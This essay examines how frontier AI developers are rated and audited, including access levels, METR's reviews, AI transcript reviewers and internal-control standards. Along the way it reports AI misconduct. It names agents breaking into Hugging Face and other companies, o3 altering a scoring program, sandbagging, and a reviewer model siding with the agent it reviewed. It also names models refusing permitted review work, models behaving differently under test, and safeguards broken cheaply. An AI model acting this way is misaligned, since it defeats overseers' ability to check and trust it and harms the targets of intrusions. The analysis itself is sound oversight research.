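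Credit agencies probably agree with each other more than ESG raters do because they are all predicting the same event, default. Agencies that agree can still be wrong, as when several gave top grades to the same bad mortgage securities, but the defaults eventually exposed that mistake. No single event could show which of two ESG raters was right about a company's conduct, and AI safety ratings have the same weakness.

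### The AI ratings that exist

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, particularly from AI. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as safety testing, current harms and protection for whistleblowers. Most of the evidence was public, but five companies also answered a questionnaire. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the area grades to produce each company's overall grade.

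No company did better than a C+. Small differences can decide a grade. OpenAI got a C with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The reviewers found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. The previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), had also criticised the lack of independent oversight.

The institute admits that it cannot verify companies' claims, and that it cannot assess how well they protect their models from theft because they rarely disclose this. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use. The experts' individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far they disagreed. Two of the indicators also favour companies that cooperate or agree with the institute. One records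 whether a company answered the questionnaire, and the other whether it endorsed a statement the institute organised in 2025 to call for a ban on developing superintelligence.

SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, examines only the safety frameworks that developers publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these for SaferAI on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would get 51%. The paper gives a quotation and reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a reader who disagrees can change a score and recalculate the total.

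This method rates developers on what they promise. A developer can score well by defining a danger threshold and then setting it too high to be useful, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot detect this. They also disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, the United Arab Emirates company that came third. Others can check their published reasoning for bias, but a larger rating business would need a rule against rating frameworks it helped to write.

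Other ratings rely on tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a security company, reports on 78 model releases. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of breaking the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance of breaking those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that they do not end up in training data. This makes the results harder to manipulate, but also harder for outsiders to check.

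Commercial raters are beginning to cover companies that use AI as well as those that build it. AIQA Global (2026) uses 250 data points to score how well businesses govern their AI. It gives no assurance about "risk outcomes, or insurance eligibility", which an insurer or investor would most want to predict. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the insurer that links its cover to audits, uses a certification standard instead of a public scale of grades.

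### Do the AI raters agree?

The table compares the five developers that three nonprofit ratings all cover. The third, AI Lab Watch (2025), is a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman.

| Developer | Future of Life Institute, overall | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks only | SaferAI, safety frameworks only | AI Lab Watch, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 34% | 27% |
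| OpenAI | C | C+ | 33% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 20% | 21% |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 21% | 5% |
| xAI | F | D | 16% | 3% |

All three put Anthropic first and xAI last. On safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI differ only in the order of Google DeepMind and Meta, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers only five companies and the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. The ratings also cover different dates. SaferAI assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company had replaced before the institute's experts gave their grades.

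The rank correlation between SaferAI's and AI Lab Watch's ratings is 0.7. But AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind about four times Meta's score, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. Differences in scope explain much of this disagreement. AI Lab Watch also considers how companies test their models, on which it gave Google DeepMind 29% and Meta 1%. That category has a weight of 27% and accounts for nearly half of the gap between the two companies' AI Lab Watch scores.

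Tests of safeguards can produce another grouping. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) reports that FAR.AI's attacks failed against models from Anthropic and OpenAI but broke the safeguards of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 for under $300 each.

Two raters can also reach opposite conclusions from identical data. SaferAI's scores for the two leading companies show how.

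| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% |
| Total if all four count equally | 34.25% | 33.25% |
| Total if governance counts for 10% and the others for 30% each | 31.3% | 32.9% |

SaferAI weights the four areas equally, which puts Anthropic first. OpenAI would move ahead if governance counted for less than about 19% of the score and the other three areas were still weighted equally. One rater might give governance a low weight because good committees do not make a model safe, while another might give it a high weight because committees decide what happens when a test goes badly. Neither can show that the other is wrong without a record of which companies later caused harm.

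### What would count as a default?

A rating is calibrated if events happen about as often as the grade implies. If an agency gives 1,000 borrowers a grade that implies a 2% chance of default within a year, about 20 of them should default. If 100 do, the grade was too generous. The agency can then correct its method, and investors can decide whether to keep trusting the agency.

The harm that matters most for frontier AI is too rare to use this way. As long as no developer causes a catastrophe of the kind the Illinois law describes, developers rated A and F have the same record.

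Less serious incidents are more common, but there are very few developers. Suppose well-rated developers have a 10% chance of a serious incident each year and badly rated ones a 20% chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 200 company-years of data from each group. With five developers in each group, that would take 40 years, and the companies and their models would change in that time.

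Incident counts also depend on how much a company does and how much it discloses. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, agents at Anthropic hacked into companies from a supposedly secure environment in 2026, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The institute rates Anthropic and OpenAI highest among developers. Their grades may have been too high, or they may run more powerful agents and report more of what goes wrong. A fair comparison would need incident rates per million tasks and the same reporting duties for every developer. The institute also uses past incidents to set its grades, so only later incidents can test them.

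Insurance claims are harder to hide than incidents, because a company has to report a loss to be paid. But claims cover only insured harm, and lawsuits can take years to settle. An insurer may also keep its data private, since knowing which customers are risky gives it an advantage over competitors.

Ratings of ordinary business products would be easier to test. Suppose 2% of well-rated products like Sifter's lead to a successful legal claim each year, compared with 4% of badly rated ones. A researcher would need about 1,100 product-years in each group to detect the difference. Following 600 products in each group for two years would be enough. A study of that size is feasible, though someone would have to collect the claims and link each one to the right version of the software.

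For frontier models, a rater could start by predicting outcomes that testers can produce on purpose. For example, it could predict that outside testers will break the safeguards of no more than one in ten A-rated models for under $1,000 within a year. Anyone could then compare the forecast with the results. This would calibrate only the part of the grade that concerns safeguards against misuse, and a high mark for governance would still rest on the rater's judgement.

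## What can an outside audit of a leading AI developer establish?

An outside auditor can establish whether a leading AI developer did what it told the public it did, such as testing a model before release. No auditor can yet establish that the developer's models are safe, or that it has disclosed all of them. How much an auditor can establish depends mainly on access, and most organisations that rate AI companies see only what the companies publish. The evaluator METR saw far more at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, but Anthropic withheld from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

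### What the auditor can see

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a new model from Lodestar, the hypothetical frontier developer, could help someone make a nerve agent. The answer may depend on the kind of access:

- With black-box access, the auditor sends the model questions and reads its answers, much as a customer would.
- With grey-box access, the auditor also sees some of the model's internal signals, which may suggest that it knows more than it writes.
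- With white-box access, the auditor has the whole model, and can retrain it to stop refusing and then measure what it knows.
- With outside-the-box access, the auditor sees what surrounds the model, such as training data, internal test results and records of decisions, and might learn that Lodestar's own chemists had already found a problem.

If an auditor has only black-box access, a model's refusal proves little, because it may come from a filter that an attacker could get around. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to also test versions without safeguards, to find out how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed.

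Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks auditors primarily need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents accomplishes no more than one without any.

Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting developers' secrets by using "clean teams" like those in company mergers, whose members see another firm's secrets but take no part in decisions that could exploit them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software and secure chips that protect both sides' secrets during a test, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

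### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. The costs and dates in the table are their rough estimates from January 2026. The dates for the top two levels assume that large investments begin soon.

| Level | Length and cost | Access | What the auditor can find | What the auditor can miss | Feasible |
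|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in safety policies | Abilities that are hard to draw out, and any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, $1 million or more | Grey-box access, logs, decision records and staff in several departments | Carelessness, broken procedures and cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
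| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Collusion, or tampering with hardware or monitoring tools | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Everything above, plus hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of cheating | Possibly late 2027 |

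The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor relies on the company's word. Suppose Lodestar claims that it tested its latest model for help with biological weapons and found nothing alarming. At AAL-1, the auditor reads Lodestar's account and runs some standard tests. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of Lodestar's own tests and uses a statistical signature to confirm that customers get the same model. At AAL-3, the auditor would watch the release decision as it happened. At AAL-4, several independent teams would assume that Lodestar might be cheating and look for evidence of it.

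The higher levels are difficult because, for example, an auditor has to account for the company's computing power to rule out secret training runs. Suppose Lodestar's chips can perform 10^27 operations in four months, and its records account for 90% of them. The remaining 10% is 10^26 operations, enough to train a model as large as those the Illinois law covers. The auditor would need nearly complete records and some way to know that nobody had falsified them.

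In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged AI companies to slow down and suggested that evaluators working inside them could verify the slowdown. An AAL-2 audit could confirm that an honest company had slowed down, but detecting a model trained in secret would take at least AAL-3 on Brundage and colleagues' scale.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Some of the contributors work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work from these recommendations. But the group openly acknowledges that AAL-1 is weak and that some other fields would not count such a short engagement as an audit.

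### How an accurate finding can mislead

Brundage and colleagues describe four forms of the abstraction error, in which an accurate finding about one part of a company gives a false picture of the whole.

One mistake is to judge a company by its most visible or best-behaved model. Lodestar may also have research models, previews for business partners and internal tools with wider permissions than its public assistant. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a real example. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. An auditor who examined only OpenAI's public models would not have tested it.

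A developer can also make a finding obsolete by changing the system's configuration, even if the model's parameters stay the same. Suppose an auditor finds that Lodestar's assistant cannot carry out a cyberattack, and Lodestar then gives the assistant a tool for running programs on the internet. The assistant is now more capable than the system the auditor tested.

A system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. Lodestar's model might refuse to write a program that steals passwords, but agree to write one piece of code that reads a file and another that sends a file to a remote server. An agent that breaks a job into small steps could combine the two to steal passwords. Judging a system by its parts can also overstate the risk, because a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls.

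Finally, a company may secure its product well but its internal systems badly. For example, Lodestar's public service might block nearly all misuse while any of 500 employees can copy the model to a laptop. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In March, METR (2026) examined an unredacted Anthropic report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, and found the evidence generally clear. In May, METR (2026) judged that another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. That report relied partly on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and question framing.

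An auditor with little access can find flaws in a developer's argument by reading it, but needs more access to confirm that the argument is sound, since the facts behind it might be wrong. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

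METR investigated how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

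METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier rate. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

The main published evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. On this index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Access to unreleased models mattered because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting acceleration.

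METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A sceptic could still doubt those conclusions, and cannot see all the evidence for them.

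In November, the chair of a committee of British MPs wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied that it would not give the committee the unredacted report. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a method for speeding up AI research would be valuable to its rivals. But it is a weaker reason for refusing to let a regulator or a second evaluator read the report in confidence, and Brundage and colleagues propose giving some regulators the full report.

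The investigation also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private reports. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double, while the private report gave a central estimate just under two and conceded that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement was not clearly false, but only someone with the private report could have known how close the estimate was to double.

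The length of the investigation and the access to internal data resemble AAL-2, but METR was answering one question about research speed. An AAL-2 audit would also examine matters such as security, misuse and how the company decides to release models.

### Using AI to read the evidence

The team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in had far more evidence than it could read. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI's agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long. If each transcript were a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about 22 years to read them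 all.

The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that this cost roughly $400,000 in model time, which is within Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a whole AAL-1 audit. The investigators also had to ask OpenAI to raise their usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute.

METR warned that its AI reviewers were often unreliable. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR also said its methods would not have held up if the reviewers had been deceptive.

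Hall and Thompson tested how well five AI models could find misbehaviour in transcripts of AI agents at work, which people had already labelled. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of innocent transcripts, the best reviewers caught nearly all the cheating on tasks, including a case where OpenAI's o3 had altered the scoring program so that every answer would pass. The best reviewers also caught about 80% of sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. People had typically produced the sandbagging cases by telling a model to sabotage a task and then deleting the instruction from its reasoning, so natural cases could be harder or easier to spot. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts.

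These error rates are good enough for some purposes. Suppose 200 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. A reviewer that catches 80% of them finds 160 and misses 40. It also wrongly flags 490 of the other 9,800, so three-quarters of its 650 flags are false alarms. People could check all 650 flagged transcripts, but that would not find the 40 the reviewer missed.

The auditor can also use the same reviewer to estimate how common sandbagging is. The reviewer flagged 6.5% of the transcripts. If the auditor knows that it flags 5% of transcripts without sandbagging and 80% of those with it, the estimated share with sandbagging is (6.5 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 2%, which is correct. However, a small error in the 5% rate can change the estimate substantially. If the reviewer actually flagged 6% of new transcripts without sandbagging, it would flag about 7.5% overall, and the auditor, still assuming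 5%, would wrongly conclude that 3.3% contained sandbagging.

Hall and Thompson similarly conclude that AI reviewers are very useful for measuring how common bad behaviour is but not yet suitable when an auditor has to catch nearly every case. Auditors need that level of detection to find a single agent that breaks into another company's servers.

Investigators can learn what the agents did by reading transcripts, but they need other evidence to find out why. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Better still, they could remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed.

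### The terms that developers offer

Anthropic changed its terms of access for independent researchers in October 2026. The journalist Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks, although Anthropic can ask the researchers to leave and a bank cannot ask its examiners to.

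Anthropic gave up the right to veto METR's reports. It had that right over the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues but did not block the review or redact anything. It can now require redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

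These terms look better than those for METR's study of research speed, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR did most of that work before the announcement, so the next assessment will better test how narrow the new categories are. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

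Edwards also called the plan to place auditors among employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo worries that auditors will find it hard to criticise people who have become their friends. METR did criticise Anthropic after eleven weeks there, which is mildly reassuring, but the risk of capture will grow if the same people stay for years. Rotating individual researchers would reduce that risk, although rotating whole audit firms has done little to solve the payment problem.

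OpenAI's arrangement for the Hugging Face investigation was narrower. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research access to the evidence on one incident after it had happened, and hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings. METR reported that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can therefore follow METR's reasoning better than in the Anthropic study, although METR spent far less time at OpenAI.

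Most evaluators get much less time and access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) found that some testers had only days to examine a model before release, where they had once had weeks. They often shared a single connection with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit. A short test that finds a dangerous ability is still strong evidence, but finding nothing may only mean that the testers ran out of time.

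Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can. If a developer refused without a good reason to show its training logs, the auditor would treat the refusal as evidence against the developer's claims about training, so the developer would gain less by withholding bad news.

### When findings expire

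Different findings go out of date at different speeds. Lodestar's board committees may work the same way for a year, but a finding about its assistant can lapse as soon as an engineer adjusts a filter. Brundage and colleagues propose matching the audit to the rate of change:

- Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as safety culture and security, once or twice a year.
- A new model, a large training run or a serious incident would trigger a separate review.
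- Software would monitor the fastest-changing parts, such as the behaviour of the public service, and alert the auditor to changes.

Each finding would also come with conditions. For example, an auditor might certify that Lodestar's filter blocked 99% of a set of dangerous requests, with the certificate valid only while the model and filter settings stayed the same. Lodestar's next update to either would cancel it automatically. The yearly audit in the Illinois law suits matters that change slowly, but as a guide to the current model's behaviour it could be many versions out of date.

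### Missing pass marks

An auditor also needs a standard to judge the evidence against, and AI safety has few that everyone accepts. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But the two disagreed about Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research, which METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed. Such disagreements between careful readers of the same private report make certification difficult, because a certificate has to give a yes or a no.

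Clearer thresholds would help auditors. To check a threshold such as "AI has doubled the speed of research", an auditor has to know which tasks count, which period to compare with and how sure to be. A company could specify these details in advance, along with the measurement that would determine whether the threshold has been met. Some judgements would remain, such as how much risk of a catastrophe is acceptable, and an auditor has no special authority to make them.

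Behavioural tests are also limited because models may recognise a test and behave differently during it. Apollo Research (2026) warns that this will become harder to detect as models improve.

### Which claims can an auditor certify today?

An auditor can check facts about an AI developer, such as its release records and how its staff log in, even if a model recognises that it is being tested or people disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Auditors can check claims, procedures and security with methods that other industries have used for years. A benchmark for internal controls would make the results easier to compare.

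The table applies this to claims Lodestar might make. It assumes AAL-2 access and a company that is not trying to deceive its auditor.

| Lodestar's claim | What the auditor would do | Can the auditor certify it today? |
|---|---|---|
| "We ran these safety tests and got these results" | Read the logs and repeat a sample of the tests | Yes, for a named version |
| "We followed our release procedure" | Compare the decision records with the written procedure, and interview the people involved | Yes, for the releases examined |
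| "Only 20 people can copy the model's parameters" | Inspect access settings and try to get around them | Yes, but a skilled thief might still succeed |
| "Customers use the model you tested" | Compare the two models' statistical signatures | Yes, until the next update |
| "Our filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests" | Run a private set of requests through the public service | Yes, for that set of requests and those settings |
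| "We have trained no secret models" | Account for all the company's computing power | No, this needs AAL-3 |
| "Our model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon" | Try to draw out the ability with every safeguard removed | No, a better tester might succeed |
| "Our models pose an acceptable risk" | Weigh all the evidence about the company | No, because nobody has agreed on the pass mark |

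A certificate for the first five claims would be useful because it would show that Lodestar keeps its promises, and the checks might expose carelessness before it caused harm. But Lodestar could be certified on all five and still release a dangerous model.

On the last three claims, an auditor can offer an opinion instead of a certificate. METR did this when it estimated research speed, giving a central figure, a wide range and an account of what it had to leave out. Such an opinion is harder to use in a contract or a law, but it addresses a more important question than whether the company followed its procedures.

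## What would a benchmark standard for a company's internal AI controls contain?

A benchmark standard would list the controls that every leading AI developer must have. For each control, it would specify the person responsible, the records that prove it worked and the result that counts as a failure. American companies already have such a benchmark for their financial reporting. There is no equivalent AI standard yet for frontier developers, especially for models that their own staff use before release. The six companies that signed the White House accord have promised to put their own minimum standards in place by the end of January 2027.

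### How listed companies check their financial controls

An internal control is a rule or check that prevents a mistake or catches it in time, such as requiring a second manager to approve any payment above $50,000. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 requires the managers of a listed company to report every year on whether its controls over financial reporting work. The company's auditor must then give its own opinion on the controls, although smaller and newly listed companies are exempt from this second requirement.

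The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires managers to assess their controls against a recognised framework from a body that consulted the public on it, not a standard of their own. Nearly all of them use *Internal Control – Integrated Framework*, which COSO, a committee of five accounting and finance associations, published in 1992 and revised in 2013. It sets out 17 principles under five components. The company still designs its own controls, but it has to show that they satisfy the principles. The table shows what each component could mean at Lodestar.

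| COSO component | In financial reporting | At Lodestar |
|---|---|---|
| Control environment | The board oversees the controls independently of management | Safety staff have enough authority to delay a launch |
| Risk assessment | The company looks for ways its accounts could be wrong, including fraud | Lodestar looks for ways each model could cause harm, including before release |
| Control activities | A second manager approves large payments | Someone outside the research team approves each new model |
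| Information and communication | Staff know how to report suspected fraud | Engineers know how to report a skipped safety test |
| Monitoring activities | Internal auditors check that the controls work | A separate team checks that the approvals really happened |

The auditor judges a control's design separately from its operation, as with the two types of SOC 2 report. A payment control that lets the manager who requests a payment also approve it is badly designed, even if everyone follows it carefully.

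A company fails if its auditor finds even one material weakness, which is a gap in the controls that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material error in the accounts. The auditor must then issue an adverse opinion on the controls, even if the accounts are correct. About one company in six failed in the first year.

### What section 404 cost and achieved

The new duty cost far more than the SEC had expected. In 2003 it estimated an average of about $91,000 a year per company, excluding the auditor's fee. Financial Executives International, an association of finance managers, later found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million in a survey. That figure included auditors' fees and came mostly from large companies, but this explains only part of the difference.

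The cost is lower for companies that come under the rule today. GAO found in 2025 that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, when companies lost their exemption from the auditor's opinion.

Evidence on the benefits is mixed. *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that exempt small companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, but that their earnings were $719 million lower because they left weaknesses unrepaired. This estimate depends on a statistical guess about which companies had undisclosed weaknesses. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compares companies just above and just below the size at which the section first applied. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously but also lost market value, so investors seem to have thought the cost too high for small companies.

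Even a good benchmark does not reveal every weakness. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later had to correct their accounts because of weak controls, and found that only about a third had disclosed the weakness at the time. Lodestar's auditors could do worse, because false accounts are usually discovered eventually, while a weak safeguard against a rare disaster may stay hidden if the disaster never happens.

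A large developer could easily afford an audit on this scale. Desai worries more about small developers, and warns that assessments they can't afford would leave gaps in the market.

### Checking a company against its own promises

Auditors in Illinois will check large developers against safety frameworks that the developers wrote themselves. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the Illinois Act also does not define the "internal controls" that the auditor must assess.

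Suppose Lodestar promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons before anyone outside the safety team uses it, while a rival promises to run such tests "where appropriate". If each company then skips the test for three of its twelve models, Lodestar's auditor has to report three deviations, but the rival's auditor may have none to report. Lodestar looks worse for the same behavior because it promised more.

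Lodestar's lawyers would probably suggest softer wording for the following year. The Act allows this if the company publishes and justifies any material change within 30 days, according to Levi and colleagues. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, which gives companies another reason to promise little. The Act lists subjects that every framework must cover, but a company can cover them all and still set itself very easy targets.

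*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out California's law, argues that companies hold much of the technical expertise and that rules written too early could lock in policies that don't work. California therefore trusts developers to design their safety practices and has public bodies verify them. The guide's argument is a strong one against writing detailed controls into a statute, but it has less force against a minimum standard that experts could revise every year and that companies could exceed.

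Two technology trade associations, CCIA and SIIA (2026), objected to a Massachusetts bill's audit duty, which is similar to the one in Illinois. They wrote that no widely recognised certification standards or licensing systems exist for AI auditors, and that compulsory audits could become "process for process's sake". They want the state to study the matter first, as Virginia is doing. They are right that these standards are missing, but a study would not write them. AI developers have no list like the 110 written security requirements that the Pentagon had years before it tried to make outside assessment compulsory.

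Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check a developer against its own policies, the applicable law and the industry's best practices, and to choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. A benchmark would turn "best practices" into written criteria. Illinois could use one without amending its law, because each developer's framework must already describe how it incorporates national and international standards. Lodestar would therefore have to address the benchmark in public.

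### Six existing candidates

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), the international standard for AI management systems, requires a company to set an AI policy, assess risks, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company decides which it needs and justifies leaving out the rest. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), sets requirements for certifiers, including what their auditors must know about AI and how they calculate the time an audit needs. A certifier can refuse a certificate over a serious failure to meet the standard. But Lodestar would decide how much risk to accept, so it could accept a high level, follow its procedures and still pass.

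The draft European standard for quality management, prEN 18286, uses legal requirements as its benchmark. A provider must identify every legal requirement that applies to each of its AI systems, choose a way to meet each one, and monitor the system after sale. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that ISO/IEC 42001 cannot replace prEN 18286, because ISO/IEC 42001 manages risks to the organisation and prEN 18286 manages risks to people outside it. This slightly overstates the difference, since ISO/IEC 42001 also requires companies to assess how their systems affect individuals and society, but it leaves them much freer to decide what to do about those effects.

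The European draft would suit Sifter's CV-scoring software better than Lodestar's models. It supports the rules on high-risk systems, which do not apply to a research model merely because it is powerful. It also depends on unfinished companion standards for risk, data and cybersecurity. Nannini and colleagues report that the drafters of the risk standard alone had to work through more than 400 requests for reconsideration.

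The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists 72 desirable outcomes under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. One is that staff have clear, documented responsibilities for managing AI risks. The framework is voluntary and sets no pass mark, so even a company that applies it badly cannot fail it.

The AI Controls Matrix (2025), from the industry association Cloud Security Alliance, is more specific. It sets out 243 control objectives on matters such as access rights, data and suppliers. A company can answer the accompanying questionnaire itself, and a "no" has consequences only if a customer or certifier requires that control.

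AIUC-1, the standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, covers AI agents that companies sell to other businesses. It combines a review of policies with quarterly technical tests, and an agent that leaks customer data in a test has failed regardless of its maker's policies.

Finally, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, proposes five security levels for model weights, the learned parameters a thief would need to run the model. It defines each level by the attacker it should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 3 should stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Level 5 should stop the most capable governments when they make the theft a top priority, which the researchers did not think any company could yet achieve alone. An auditor can test level 3 by hiring skilled intruders, but cannot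 test level 5 the same way because that would require hiring a foreign intelligence service.

| Candidate | What it covers | Who decides what is good enough | Can a company fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages its AI | Mostly the company | Yes, but largely against its own targets |
| prEN 18286 | Quality management for high-risk systems | EU law | Yes, once it is final |
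| NIST's framework | Any organisation's AI risks | The company | No |
| AI Controls Matrix | Security and governance of AI services | The customer or certifier | Only if someone makes the controls compulsory |
| AIUC-1 | AI agents for business | The standard's authors | Yes, including on technical tests |
| RAND's security levels | Theft of model weights | The authors, for each type of attacker | Yes, though nobody can fully test the top levels |

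None of the six specifies who must approve a powerful new model before a developer's own staff start using it. A benchmark for Lodestar could borrow RAND's security levels for preventing theft, AIUC-1's repeated tests and ISO/IEC 42006's rules for auditors, but it would need new controls for decisions inside the company.

### The standards due in January 2027

The White House accord could produce some of those controls. By 31 December 2026, each signatory has to announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. Stan reports that each company must also have "minimum internal standards" for the controls in place by 31 January 2027.

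The accord described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) gives an idea of what the standards should cover. Under the accord, companies should monitor what their models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The monitoring should include cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack into systems or gain access to them in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.

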